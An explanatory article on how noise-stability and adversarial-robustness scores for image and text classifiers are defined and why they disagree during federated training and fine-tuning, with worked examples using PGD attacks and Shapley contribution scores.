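# Why noise-stability and adversarial-robustness scores can disagree as a model is trained

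## What do noise-stability and adversarial-robustness scores measure?

In machine learning, robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving reliable predictions when its inputs change. Some changes are accidental, such as sensor noise, image compression, or fog in front of a camera. Others are made by someone who wants the model to fail. Resistance to these deliberate changes is called adversarial robustness, a term used in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a study of the software developers use to test robustness. Researchers usually measure the two kinds of robustness separately, using a noise-stability score for how steady a model's answers are under random noise and an adversarial-robustness score for how well they hold up under deliberate attack.

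Both scores can change a lot while a model trains, but they need not change together, and neither has to follow the model's accuracy. Some of the disagreement reflects real changes in the model, and some arises only because the scores count different things over different sets of inputs.

### Classifiers, training and accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, including "cat", "ship" and "truck". The classifier receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of the 32 × 32 pixels. Experimenters commonly rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

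Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through many simple arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. During training, a program feeds the network labelled examples and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to test the model as it was after one, ten or a hundred passes through the data.

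Write M(x) for the label that the model returns on input x, and y for the true label. Test accuracy is the share of right answers on examples that the training program never used:

accuracy = Pr[ M(x) = y ]

Pr stands for the share of test inputs for which the statement in brackets holds.

### Random noise

Gaussian noise of size σ changes each number in the input by a random amount, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.1 and colour values are on a scale from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the values move by less than 0.1 and about one in twenty moves by more than 0.2, which makes the picture look grainy.

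Noise stability is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when somebody adds such noise, n, to them:

noise stability = Pr[ M(x + n) = M(x) ]

Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, calls this formula "reliability" and uses it as one of two robustness scores for models that several parties train together. The formula does not include the true label y, so a model that mistakes a ship for a truck gets full credit if it still predicts "truck" when the picture is grainy. Pejo intends this, because most robustness metrics rise with accuracy, which makes it unclear whether a model is more stable or just more accurate.

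The idea of noise stability predates the name. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made sequences of slightly altered photographs and counted how often a network's label flipped. For noise, they compared each noisy picture with the clean original, so their "flip probability" is one minus noise stability. They separately measured corruption robustness, which is accuracy on inputs degraded by ordinary faults such as blur, snow or sensor noise. Unlike noise stability, corruption robustness depends on the correct label y, so a consistently wrong answer does not raise the score.

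### Deliberate attack

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, computed to make the model answer wrongly. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change each value in the input by at most ε. A typical budget for photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by up to eight. A person would normally give the original and altered pictures the same label.

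Finding the most damaging change within the budget is an optimisation problem. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat it as the reverse of training. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed data, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. They use projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for this change.

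1. Begin at the original input x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
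4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep it within the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Many evaluators then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with L for the loss and Π for the projection, each round is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L( x(t), y ) ) )

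Suppose one colour value starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.031, the step is 0.010, and the gradient keeps pointing upward. The value goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The next step would take it to 0.540, and the projection cuts it back to 0.531. If the gradient then changes sign, the value comes down to 0.521. All the other values are moving at the same time, and their movements can change the gradient for this one, which is why many short steps generally do more damage than a single long one. (The name is slightly confusing, as the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

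PGD searches for the worst possible change to an input, but it may not find it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were very similar. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they allowed that PGD might miss isolated, more damaging changes. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong attack may also need thousands of steps to give an accurate estimate. A better attack may succeed where PGD fails, so a measured score can overstate a model's robustness, sometimes grossly if the attack malfunctions. A successful attack within the budget, however, proves that the model has a weakness.

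### Three scores from one attack

An adversarial-robustness score also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. The first compares the model's answer on the changed input with its answer on the original, and the second compares it with the true label of the original. They prefer the third, which compares it with the true label of the changed input, because only that guarantees a real mistake. This definition is the cleanest in theory but hard to use, because labels for the changed inputs are usually unavailable (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019). All three agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter its true label, but otherwise they can disagree.

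Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly even under attack:

robust accuracy = Pr[ M(x + δ) = y for every change δ within ε ]

Conditional robustness has the same successes on top and a smaller group underneath. It leaves out every input that the model got wrong before the attack started:

conditional robustness = Pr[ M(x + δ) = y for every δ within ε, given that M(x) = y ]

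Pejo calls this "resilience". Adversarial consistency drops the true label altogether, as noise stability does:

adversarial consistency = Pr[ M(x + δ) = M(x) for every δ within ε ]

In practice, a test covers only the changes δ that the attack tried, not every δ. Standard PGD raises the loss on the true label, so on an input that the model already gets wrong, it may only push the model further toward the same wrong answer. To measure adversarial consistency on such inputs, the attack has to raise the loss on the model's own answer instead.

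The first two scores are tied together by accuracy. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, observe that the robust inputs are exactly those that are both correctly classified and stable. "No change" is one of the changes within the budget, so an input that is correct under all of them is correct to begin with. The share of inputs that are correct and stable equals the share that are correct, times the share of those that are also stable. Hence

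robust accuracy = accuracy × conditional robustness

Pejo illustrates the scores with a toy test set of six inputs. The model classifies four correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify one of those four. Accuracy is 4/6, conditional robustness is 3/4, and robust accuracy is their product, 3/6. This identity is exact if the evaluator counts every initially misclassified input as a failure, including any that the attack moves into the correct class.

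A model that has learned nothing and answers "cat" for every picture is right only on the cats, so its accuracy is 0.10 on a test set divided equally among ten classes, one of them cats. Neither noise nor an attack can change its answer, so its noise stability, conditional robustness and adversarial consistency are all 1. Its robust accuracy is its accuracy times its conditional robustness, or 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.

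At the start of training, a model may give all or nearly all inputs the same label. Wu and colleagues note that an untrained network that always gives the same label is perfectly stable by their stability score, which is another name for adversarial consistency, and that training tends to reduce this stability. A fall from a very high starting score may therefore mean little more than that the model has begun to distinguish between its inputs.

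Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, would not count steady wrong answers as robustness. They call an input "robustly wrong" when the model misclassifies it and gives the same wrong answer under disturbance, and they argue that this is not a meaningful form of robustness. Published code for an earlier method seemed to include misclassified inputs in a robustness score, so they corrected this in their own experiments. That is surely right for anyone who relies on the model's answers. Pejo, however, wants to isolate steadiness from correctness, and for that purpose steady errors count too. Even under the stricter rule, the "cat" model keeps its perfect conditional robustness, because its answers never change on the cats it gets right, so the problem remains unless we also look at accuracy.

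### How two scores of the same attack disagree

Suppose that, under the same attack and budget, an early checkpoint has accuracy 0.25 and conditional robustness 0.9, and a later one has accuracy 0.80 and conditional robustness 0.3. On a test set of 1,000 images, the early model classifies 250 correctly, and 225 of those stay correct under attack. The later model classifies 800 correctly, and 240 stay correct. Robust accuracy has risen slightly, from 0.225 to 0.24, while conditional robustness has dropped by two thirds.

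Both numbers are correct. Robust accuracy rises whenever accuracy grows by a larger factor than conditional robustness shrinks, and here accuracy grew by a factor of 3.2 while conditional robustness shrank by a factor of 3. A chart of robust accuracy would therefore look roughly level even as conditional robustness fell steeply.

We can't tell from these totals whether training weakened answers that used to be robust. The same 225 images may survive at both checkpoints, along with 15 of the 550 images that the model has newly learned to classify, which gives 240 out of 800. In this case no image has lost its robustness, and the score has fallen because it now also averages over many new correct answers that are fragile. Alternatively, most of the original 225 may have become vulnerable while enough others became robust to give the same total.

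Adversarial consistency could rise or fall between the two checkpoints, because it also depends on the wrong answers. The early checkpoint has 750 wrong answers, so its score can be anywhere from 0.225, if none of them is steady, to 0.975, if all are. The later checkpoint has only 200, so its score can be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.44.

The same kind of reversal occurs in real models. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone, a network trained with clean logit pairing had a robust accuracy of 49.05%, slightly above the 48.41% for one trained with adversarial logit pairing. Their ordinary accuracies were 81.47% and 73.98%. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives a conditional robustness of about 60% for the first network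 and 65% for the second, which reverses their order. Which network is "more robust" therefore depends on whether the term refers to the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack or the chance that a correct answer stays correct under attack.

### The average change and the worst change

Noise stability differs from all three attack scores in a more basic way, because it averages over random changes to the input, while an attack searches for a single change that does harm. If one allowed change in a million flips the model's answer on some input, the answer stays the same under 99.9999% of random changes, so the input's noise-stability score is almost perfect, but its score under an ideal attack is zero.

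*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. For a single input, the worst-case score is 1 if no change within the budget makes the model wrong, and 0 if any does. The average-case score is the probability that the model is right after a random change within the same budget. If the worst-case score is 1, the average-case score is also 1, and if the worst-case score is 0, the average-case score is at least 0 because it is a probability. So the worst-case score never exceeds the average-case score, for a single input or for a whole test set.

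It can be very much lower. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, counting only the images that it classified correctly to begin with. In one comparison they used evenly spread random noise and ten steps of PGD at three budgets:

| Budget ε | Right answers that survive random noise | Right answers that survive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 34.91% |
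| 8/255 | 99.30% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 0.05% |

Quadrupling the budget lowers the network's score by less than three points under noise but by nearly the whole score under attack. The adversarial score also depends on the attack's strength. In a separate comparison at the largest budget, 95.28% of right answers stayed correct under Gaussian noise, 3.10% under PGD with only three steps, and none under AutoAttack.

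The noise figures here are similar to noise stability, but they leave out the images that the network got wrong. The network's accuracy was 87.72%, and 95.28% of its correct answers were stable under Gaussian noise. Noise stability over all the images could therefore be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, depending on how stable the wrong answers were. The gap between the noise figures and the attack scores is far too wide for this to matter, but a change of a few points in noise stability between two checkpoints could come from the wrong answers alone.

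A model's worst-case performance is guaranteed to be no better than its average performance only when the attack and the noise share a budget, and in practice they often do not. Gaussian noise has no upper limit. With σ = 0.1, it moves roughly three quarters of an image's colour values by more than 8/255, which is further than an attacker with a budget of ε = 8/255 could move any of them. A model may therefore do worse under the noise than under the attack, so the two scores are hard to interpret without knowing both σ and ε.

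### Reliability, resilience, robustness

Researchers also use these terms to mean other things. Pejo complains that reliability and resilience are "frequently conflated" as robustness. Seven years earlier, Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that adversarial attacks were such a popular topic that "robustness" often meant only adversarial robustness.

Standards and audit schemes define robustness in other ways. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites documents from the International Organization for Standardization in which robustness includes both resilience and reliability, as well as other work that treats robustness and resilience as the same thing. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), an auditing scheme, instead places both robustness and resilience under reliability. In that scheme, resilience means recovering from a disruption or failing gracefully,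 which is unrelated to the share of correct answers that stay correct under PGD. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on standards for the European Union's AI Act, argues that no single abstract definition is adequate, because what counts as robust depends on the system's assumptions and goals.

Even the narrower term, "Adversarial Robustness" (AR), has more than one definition. In *Robust ART*, a benchmark of image models, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) define it as the share of correctly classified inputs that survive an attack, which is conditional robustness. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, AR is the share of all inputs that survive, which is robust accuracy, but the noise scores in the same table count only correctly classified inputs. For a network that they trained on PGD attacks, the table gives an accuracy of 83.83%, a score of 99.63% under random noise and a score of 49.46% under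 a 20-step PGD attack. If the attack score also counted only correctly classified inputs, it would be 59%.

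## How did the scores move in ten rounds of federated training?

Pejo measured noise stability and conditional robustness after each round of federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Both scores fell sharply on photographs while accuracy rose. Noise stability stayed well above conditional robustness on film reviews, and nothing changed much on census records.

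### One round of training

Suppose four hospitals want a shared classifier but cannot show each other their patients' records. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its own data and becomes a "client" of a central server. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as training a model on the union of the clients' datasets without any client sharing raw data. Training happens in rounds, each with four steps.

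1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. The clients send their changed parameters back.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to clients with more data.

With n_k for the number of examples held by client k, n for the total and ω_k for that client's parameters, the new shared model is

ω = Σ (n_k / n) · ω_k

If a client with 3,000 examples returns 0.2 for a parameter and a client with 1,000 returns 0.6, the server sets it to 0.3. The checkpoint at the end of a round is therefore an average of several networks, and no client trained that exact network.

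This averaging rule comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), where a model took 2,000 rounds to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pejo's ten rounds are a short run, although the two counts aren't directly comparable because only a tenth of the clients took part in each of the 2,000 rounds, and a client can do much more work per round than those did.

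Pejo trained with 4 clients and with 20, and repeated each experiment five times. In some runs, Pejo divided the examples among the clients at random, so their data were similar (IID, or "independent and identically distributed"). In the others, the clients held different mixtures of examples.

| | CIFAR-10 | IMDB | ADULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Photograph, 3,072 numbers | Film review, turned into 512 numbers | Census record, 108 numbers |
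| Possible answers | Ten objects | Positive or negative | High or low income |
| Training / test examples | 30,000 / 8,000 | 20,000 / 5,000 | 40,000 / 10,000 |
| Noise σ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PGD budget ε | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.3 |
| PGD steps | 40 | 5 | 40 |

### Where the scores parted

On CIFAR-10, noise stability and conditional robustness were both about 0.9 after the first round. In later rounds, both fell to between 0.05 and 0.3 while accuracy rose. The two robustness scores followed a similar path, so the divergence on CIFAR-10 was between accuracy and robustness, not between the two robustness scores.

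On IMDB, noise stability stayed between 0.6 and 0.8, and conditional robustness ranged from 0.05 to 0.4. Neither score rose or fell steadily.

On ADULT, all the scores were roughly flat. Pejo attributes this to the model having learned this simple task in the first round and changed little afterwards. If so, any exchange of robustness for accuracy happened during that round, before the first measurement, so a chart with one point per round could not show it.

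The curves looked much the same whether or not the clients had similar data. Pejo notes that training optimises accuracy and does not account for robustness. He leaves a fuller explanation to future work because the study is mainly about the clients.

Federated training may have little to do with the decline. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) compares federated and centrally trained networks stopped at the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at 75% accuracy, a small federated network had a robust accuracy of 3.68% under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 1.24% for the centrally trained one. On ImageNet200, a larger image dataset, the figures were 13.42% and 3.68% at 55% accuracy and a smaller attack budget.

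In a federated run from the same comparison, further training on ImageNet200 raised the network's accuracy from 55.03% to 60.59% and its robust accuracy from 13.42% to 15.68%. Conditional robustness, which is robust accuracy divided by accuracy, therefore rose from 24% to 26%. The rise is small and starts from a model that had already learned a good deal, but it shows that federated training does not always produce a curve like Pejo's on CIFAR-10.

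### Was the first-round model robust?

A score of 0.9 under Pejo's attack on CIFAR-10 is suspiciously good, because the attack's budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the typical 8/255. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every value by up to 76 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

At that smaller attack budget, the ordinary federated CIFAR-10 models in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* had almost no robustness. A ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, finished with 0.02% robust accuracy. The small network finished with 3.98%, which means it kept about 5% of its right answers. Even a federated ResNet50 trained on attacked images kept only about 48%. It is hard to believe that Pejo's model, after one round and without such training, could both tell the ten classes apart and keep 90% of its right answers under a far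 larger attack.

The budget also limits robustness. If two photographs differ by at most 0.6 in every colour value, the attacker can turn both into the same halfway picture. The model gives that picture a single label, so if one photograph shows a ship and the other a truck, the model must fail on at least one of them.

The 0.3 could be smaller than it looks, depending on how the colour values were scaled. If Pejo had left them on a scale from 0 to 255, both the attack and the noise would be invisible, and noise that faint could hardly have brought noise stability down to 0.3 or less. Experimenters also sometimes standardise the colours so that each channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, 0.3 would be roughly 19/255, still more than twice the usual budget.

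Pejo's PGD attack has a small flaw. It takes 40 steps of 0.007, so a colour value that starts at its original level can move by at most 0.28 and never reaches the limit of 0.3. Starting from a random point lets some values reach the limit, but others start offset in the direction opposite to the attack's steps and end up further from it. The flaw matters little because in either case the attack can still make changes many times larger than 8/255.

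PGD can also fail when a model's gradients are misleading, which makes conditional robustness look too high. That alone would not explain the first-round scores, because noise stability was also about 0.9 and random noise does not use gradients.

A simpler explanation for both scores is that, after one round, the model may have been giving nearly every photograph the same label, like the model that always answers "cat". Pejo does not test this. The paper's appendix describes the networks and gives more client scores, but not how often the model predicted each class.

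To see how well this explanation would fit, suppose there are 1,000 test photographs, 100 from each class. Suppose also that at both checkpoints, noise and attack change every answer except "frog".

| | First round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| "Frog" answers | 900 | 100 |
| Right answers | 111, of which 100 are frogs | 700, of which 70 are frogs |
| Accuracy | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Noise stability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
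| Conditional robustness | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Robust accuracy | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Both robustness scores fall from 0.9 to 0.1, as steeply as Pejo's did, but the model had hardly any robustness to begin with. Its robust accuracy falls only from 0.10 to 0.07. Early in training, it classifies almost every input as a frog. Later, its predictions are spread over ten classes, nine of which are fragile.

Some networks do start out like this. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) tested untrained networks on pictures of cats and dogs. Networks of one common design most often put all the pictures in the same class, while those of another most often split them evenly. The bias can persist into training, and the stronger it was at the start, the longer training took to remove it. Pejo's network has one feature of the biased design, a step called ReLU that replaces negative signals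 with zero. But it was trained for a full round before the first measurement, which may have been enough to remove the bias.

Accuracy after round one would help to settle the matter. When all classes are equally common in the test set, Francazi and colleagues show that

accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of the most frequent answer − 1 / number of classes)

With ten classes, a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time can be at most 20% accurate. If Pejo's first-round model was 50% accurate, its most common answer made up at most 60% of its answers, which rules out the extreme form of the frog explanation, where that figure is 90%. An accuracy close to 10% would make the extreme form very likely.

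### Averaged networks and stale statistics

Batch normalisation might also have made the first-round model behave oddly. Pejo's CIFAR-10 network uses this technique, which rescales the signals inside a network by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. During training, the network calculates these statistics from the current batch of examples. During testing, it uses running averages collected in training, which can be badly out of date in the early stages.

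Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured this effect in an image network trained for 100 passes through the data with very large batches. After 30 passes, the network's error rate was 52.8% with the running averages and 39.4% when they recalculated the statistics for the same parameters. By the end of training, the two error rates were nearly equal, at 24.0% and 23.7%. The running averages can therefore make an early checkpoint look much worse than it would with recalculated statistics.

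Federated averaging adds another error. Guerraoui and colleagues point out that common software averages the clients' variances and ignores the differences between their means. Suppose a signal has a mean of −2 at one client and +2 at another, with a variance of 1 at each. The average variance is 1, but the variance over the combined data is 1 + 4 = 5. The shared model then divides the signal by 1 instead of √5, or about 2.2, so the signal comes out more than twice as large as it should.

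Averaging the parameters can have the opposite effect. *REPAIR* (2022) documents a "variance collapse" in networks made by blending two separately trained ones, where the internal signals vary too little from one input to the next. Correcting the scale of those signals raised the accuracy of blended ResNet50s on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from below 1% to 56.5%. A network with collapsed signals may well give nearly the same answer to every input. However, federated clients start each round from a shared model, so their networks should have less opportunity to drift apart than networks trained separately from the start.

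Collapsed signals would make the model's answers more uniform, but an underestimated variance inflates the signals, which need not have that effect. Wu and Johnson found that 1,000 to 10,000 examples are enough to recalculate the normalisation statistics accurately, so correcting the first-round model and scoring it again would take little compute. If its robustness score dropped sharply after the correction, the original 0.9 came from faulty normalisation.

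### How steady were the film reviews?

The gap on IMDB raises a different problem, because the noise was very large and the attack was very small. Pejo's classifier takes as its input a list of 512 numbers, which a separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, produces from each review. According to documentation from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, these lists are approximately normalised, meaning the squares of the 512 numbers add up to about 1. A typical number is therefore about 0.044 in size.

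Noise with σ = 0.1 is more than twice the typical size of the 512 numbers that represent the review. The whole noise vector has a length of 0.1 × √512 ≈ 2.3, compared with 1 for the review. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.0015, about one sixty-seventh of σ.

Even when noise overwhelms the input, 60% to 80% of the answers stay the same, partly because there are only two possible answers. If noise wiped out every trace of the review, a model that outputs "positive" and "negative" equally often would still repeat its original answer half the time. With ten equally common answers, it would do so a tenth of the time.

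A simple correction puts the two datasets on a common scale. With K equally common answers, suppose that noise has no effect on a share s of the inputs and makes the answer random on the rest. Then

noise stability = s + (1 − s) / K

For IMDB, a noise stability of 0.6 gives s = 0.2, and 0.8 gives s = 0.6. For CIFAR-10, 0.3 gives s = 0.22. So the lowest IMDB score (0.6) is about as good as the highest of the late CIFAR-10 scores (0.3), even though it looks much better.

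The low conditional robustness on IMDB may even help to explain the noise scores. The following calculation is not from Pejo, and it treats the classifier as simpler than it was. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "positive" if the total is above a threshold. If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, noise moves the total by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attack can move the total by at most 0.0015 × √512 ≈ 0.034, but always in the harmful direction.

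Any review that the attack can flip must therefore lie within 0.034 of the threshold, and noise flips a review that close between 37% and 50% of the time. If conditional robustness is 0.4, 60% of the right answers are that close, and noise can leave at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.63 = 78% of right answers unchanged. If conditional robustness is 0.05, the maximum is 65%. Pejo's noise scores ran from 0.6 to 0.8.

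The match is rough, since Pejo's network has extra layers and noise stability also counts wrong answers. But it suggests that the IMDB model was not very stable under noise, so many of its answers may have stayed the same more or less by chance.

### Which clients made the model robust?

Pejo mainly asked how to divide credit among clients, and specifically whether a consortium that rewards members for improving accuracy also rewards those who improve robustness.

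The standard tool is the Shapley value, which averages how much a client adds to a score over every order in which the clients might join. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.10 before training, 0.50 after training with client A alone, 0.40 with client B alone, and 0.60 with both. A adds 0.40 if it joins first and 0.20 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. B adds 0.30 if it joins first and 0.10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to the total gain of 0.50. The same calculation works for noise stability or any other score.

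The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of clients, so Pejo used GTG-Shapley, an approximation that samples some of the orders and skips steps that make little difference. Pejo also tried leave-one-out, which measures only how much the score drops when one client is missing. In the example, leave-one-out gives A 0.20 and B 0.10.

Pejo then used Spearman's correlation to compare the clients' ranking on accuracy with their ranking on each robustness score. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. In the table, NS stands for noise stability and CR for conditional robustness.

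| Data and clients | GTG: accuracy and NS | GTG: accuracy and CR | Leave-one-out: accuracy and NS | Leave-one-out: accuracy and CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT, 4 alike | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| ADULT, 4 different | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| ADULT, 20 alike | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| ADULT, 20 different | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.34 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 alike | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
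| CIFAR-10, 4 different | −0.32 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 alike | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 different | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.55 |
| IMDB, 4 alike | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| IMDB, 4 different | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| IMDB, 20 alike | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| IMDB, 20 different | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

Pejo concludes from the GTG results that contributions to accuracy and to trustworthiness are largely independent, with correlations below 0.1 in size apart from "a few exceptions". For the two robustness scores, nine of the 24 GTG correlations are exceptions, all of them with four clients. Under leave-one-out, 13 of the 24 correlations are exceptions.

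Rankings of only four clients often agree or disagree by chance. If each figure is an average over five independent runs, unrelated rankings would typically give values within about 0.26 of zero for four clients and 0.10 for twenty. By that standard, even the −0.39 for CIFAR-10 under GTG is weak evidence. The leave-one-out figures for twenty CIFAR-10 clients, from −0.25 to −0.55, are much harder to explain by chance.

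On CIFAR-10, all sixteen correlations are negative, so the clients that contributed more to accuracy tended to contribute less to robustness. "Independent" understates this relationship, at least under leave-one-out. The negative correlations may also be a by-product of the first-round problem. If the early model classifies nearly everything as a frog, a client that trains it to recognise trucks will improve accuracy and may lower both robustness scores.

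In contrast, the two robustness contributions were positively correlated. Among four clients with different data, the correlation was above 0.5 on all three datasets, including IMDB, where the model's two scores were far apart. A client can therefore push both scores in the same direction even when one is much higher than the other.

The weak link between accuracy and robustness could partly reflect unreliable contribution scores, because random error pulls correlations toward zero. An earlier study, *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to doubt GTG's scores. Its five clients had increasingly bad CIFAR-10 labels, from all intact for the first to completely random for the fifth. GTG gave them 0.203, 0.193, 0.197, 0.218 and 0.189, so the highest score went to the fourth client, which had about three quarters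 of its labels redrawn at random. A method that needs less computation, comparing the direction of each client's update with that of the shared model, ranked all five correctly.

*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Shapley scores calculated round by round have a related weakness. They change with the rule for combining the clients' models, even when the rules give similar accuracy. In Pejo's data, the scores also varied between rounds. For twenty CIFAR-10 clients with different data, contributions to conditional robustness had a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.015 for contributions to accuracy.

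The two robustness contributions correlated above 0.5, so error cannot have hidden all of the signal. But a correlation of −0.04 between two noisy rankings is poor evidence that the underlying contributions are unrelated. The near-zero correlation does support Pejo's practical advice that a consortium concerned with robustness should measure it directly and not assume that its most accurate members are providing it.

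## What happens to robustness when a pretrained model is fine-tuned?

Pejo took the first measurement after a full round of training, so it missed any changes during that round. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) examined the start of training in much more detail, testing models after every 50 parameter updates, and found that robustness under attack rose before it fell.

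Their models started from pretrained networks. Developers often take a network already trained on a very large, general dataset (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller dataset for their own task (fine-tuning). The pretrained network already responds to useful patterns such as edges, textures and parts of objects, so fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training from scratch.

### Seven ways to fine-tune one model

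Li and colleagues started every run from the same network, a vision transformer called ViT-Base. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different patches, and a feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a dataset of 14 million images in 21,843 classes.

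The team compared seven methods of fine-tuning, which differ in what training may change:

| Method | What training changes |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every parameter |
| Linear probing | Only the final layer, which turns the network's features into a label |
| BitFit | The bias terms, which are constants that the network adds to its signals |
| LoRA | A correction to the attention layers, built from two small matrices |
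| Adapter | Small extra layers between the existing ones |
| Compacter | Extra layers like Adapter's, in a more compressed form |
| (IA)³ | Factors that scale the signals inside each block up or down |

Whatever the method, the network also needs a new final layer, because the new task has its own labels. This layer starts with random parameters.

The team used five datasets for the attacks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech-256 (30,607 photographs in 256 classes), CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). They kept a sixth, DomainNet, for testing out-of-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on data from a different source or style than the training data. They fine-tuned 231 models and ran about 2,100 tests under attack and 2,000 on out-of-distribution data.

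The attack was PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 15 steps of 0.25/255. Li and colleagues ran it every 50 updates up to update 700, then every 1,000 up to update 3,000, and every 6,000 after that.

### Robustness rose, then fell

On Caltech-256, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates under BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning. Robustness climbed to about 25% near update 400 and then fell steadily to about 10%, a little more slowly under LoRA and Adapter. Robustness rose and then fell under all seven methods, and the decline began within the first three passes through the data.

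The robustness score seems to be robust accuracy, which counts all test images. If so, about 250 of every 1,000 test images withstood the attack at update 400, and about 100 did at the end. At least 150 must therefore have lost their robustness, assuming PGD found weaknesses about as well in the early model as in the late one. A fall in conditional robustness alone would not prove this, because newly correct but fragile answers can also lower it.

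Conditional robustness also fell, from at least 28% (0.25 / 0.90) at the peak to about 11% (0.10 / 0.90) at the end. The 28% figure assumes that accuracy at the peak was no higher than 90%.

Pejo's CIFAR-10 model may have looked robust at first because it gave nearly every picture the same label, but that can't explain the peak here. With 256 equally common classes, a model that always gives the same label has a robust accuracy of 1/256, or 0.4%. To get 25% of the images right under attack, a model must use at least 64 labels. (The classes in Caltech-256 vary in size, but not by enough to change the conclusion.) So the model was already telling many classes apart at update 400, before its robustness fell.

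The shape of the curve rules out the same explanation even if the score is conditional robustness. A model that gives every input the same answer has a conditional robustness of 1, so the curve would start at its highest point and could only fall. But in Li's runs on Caltech-256, accuracy and robustness both started low.

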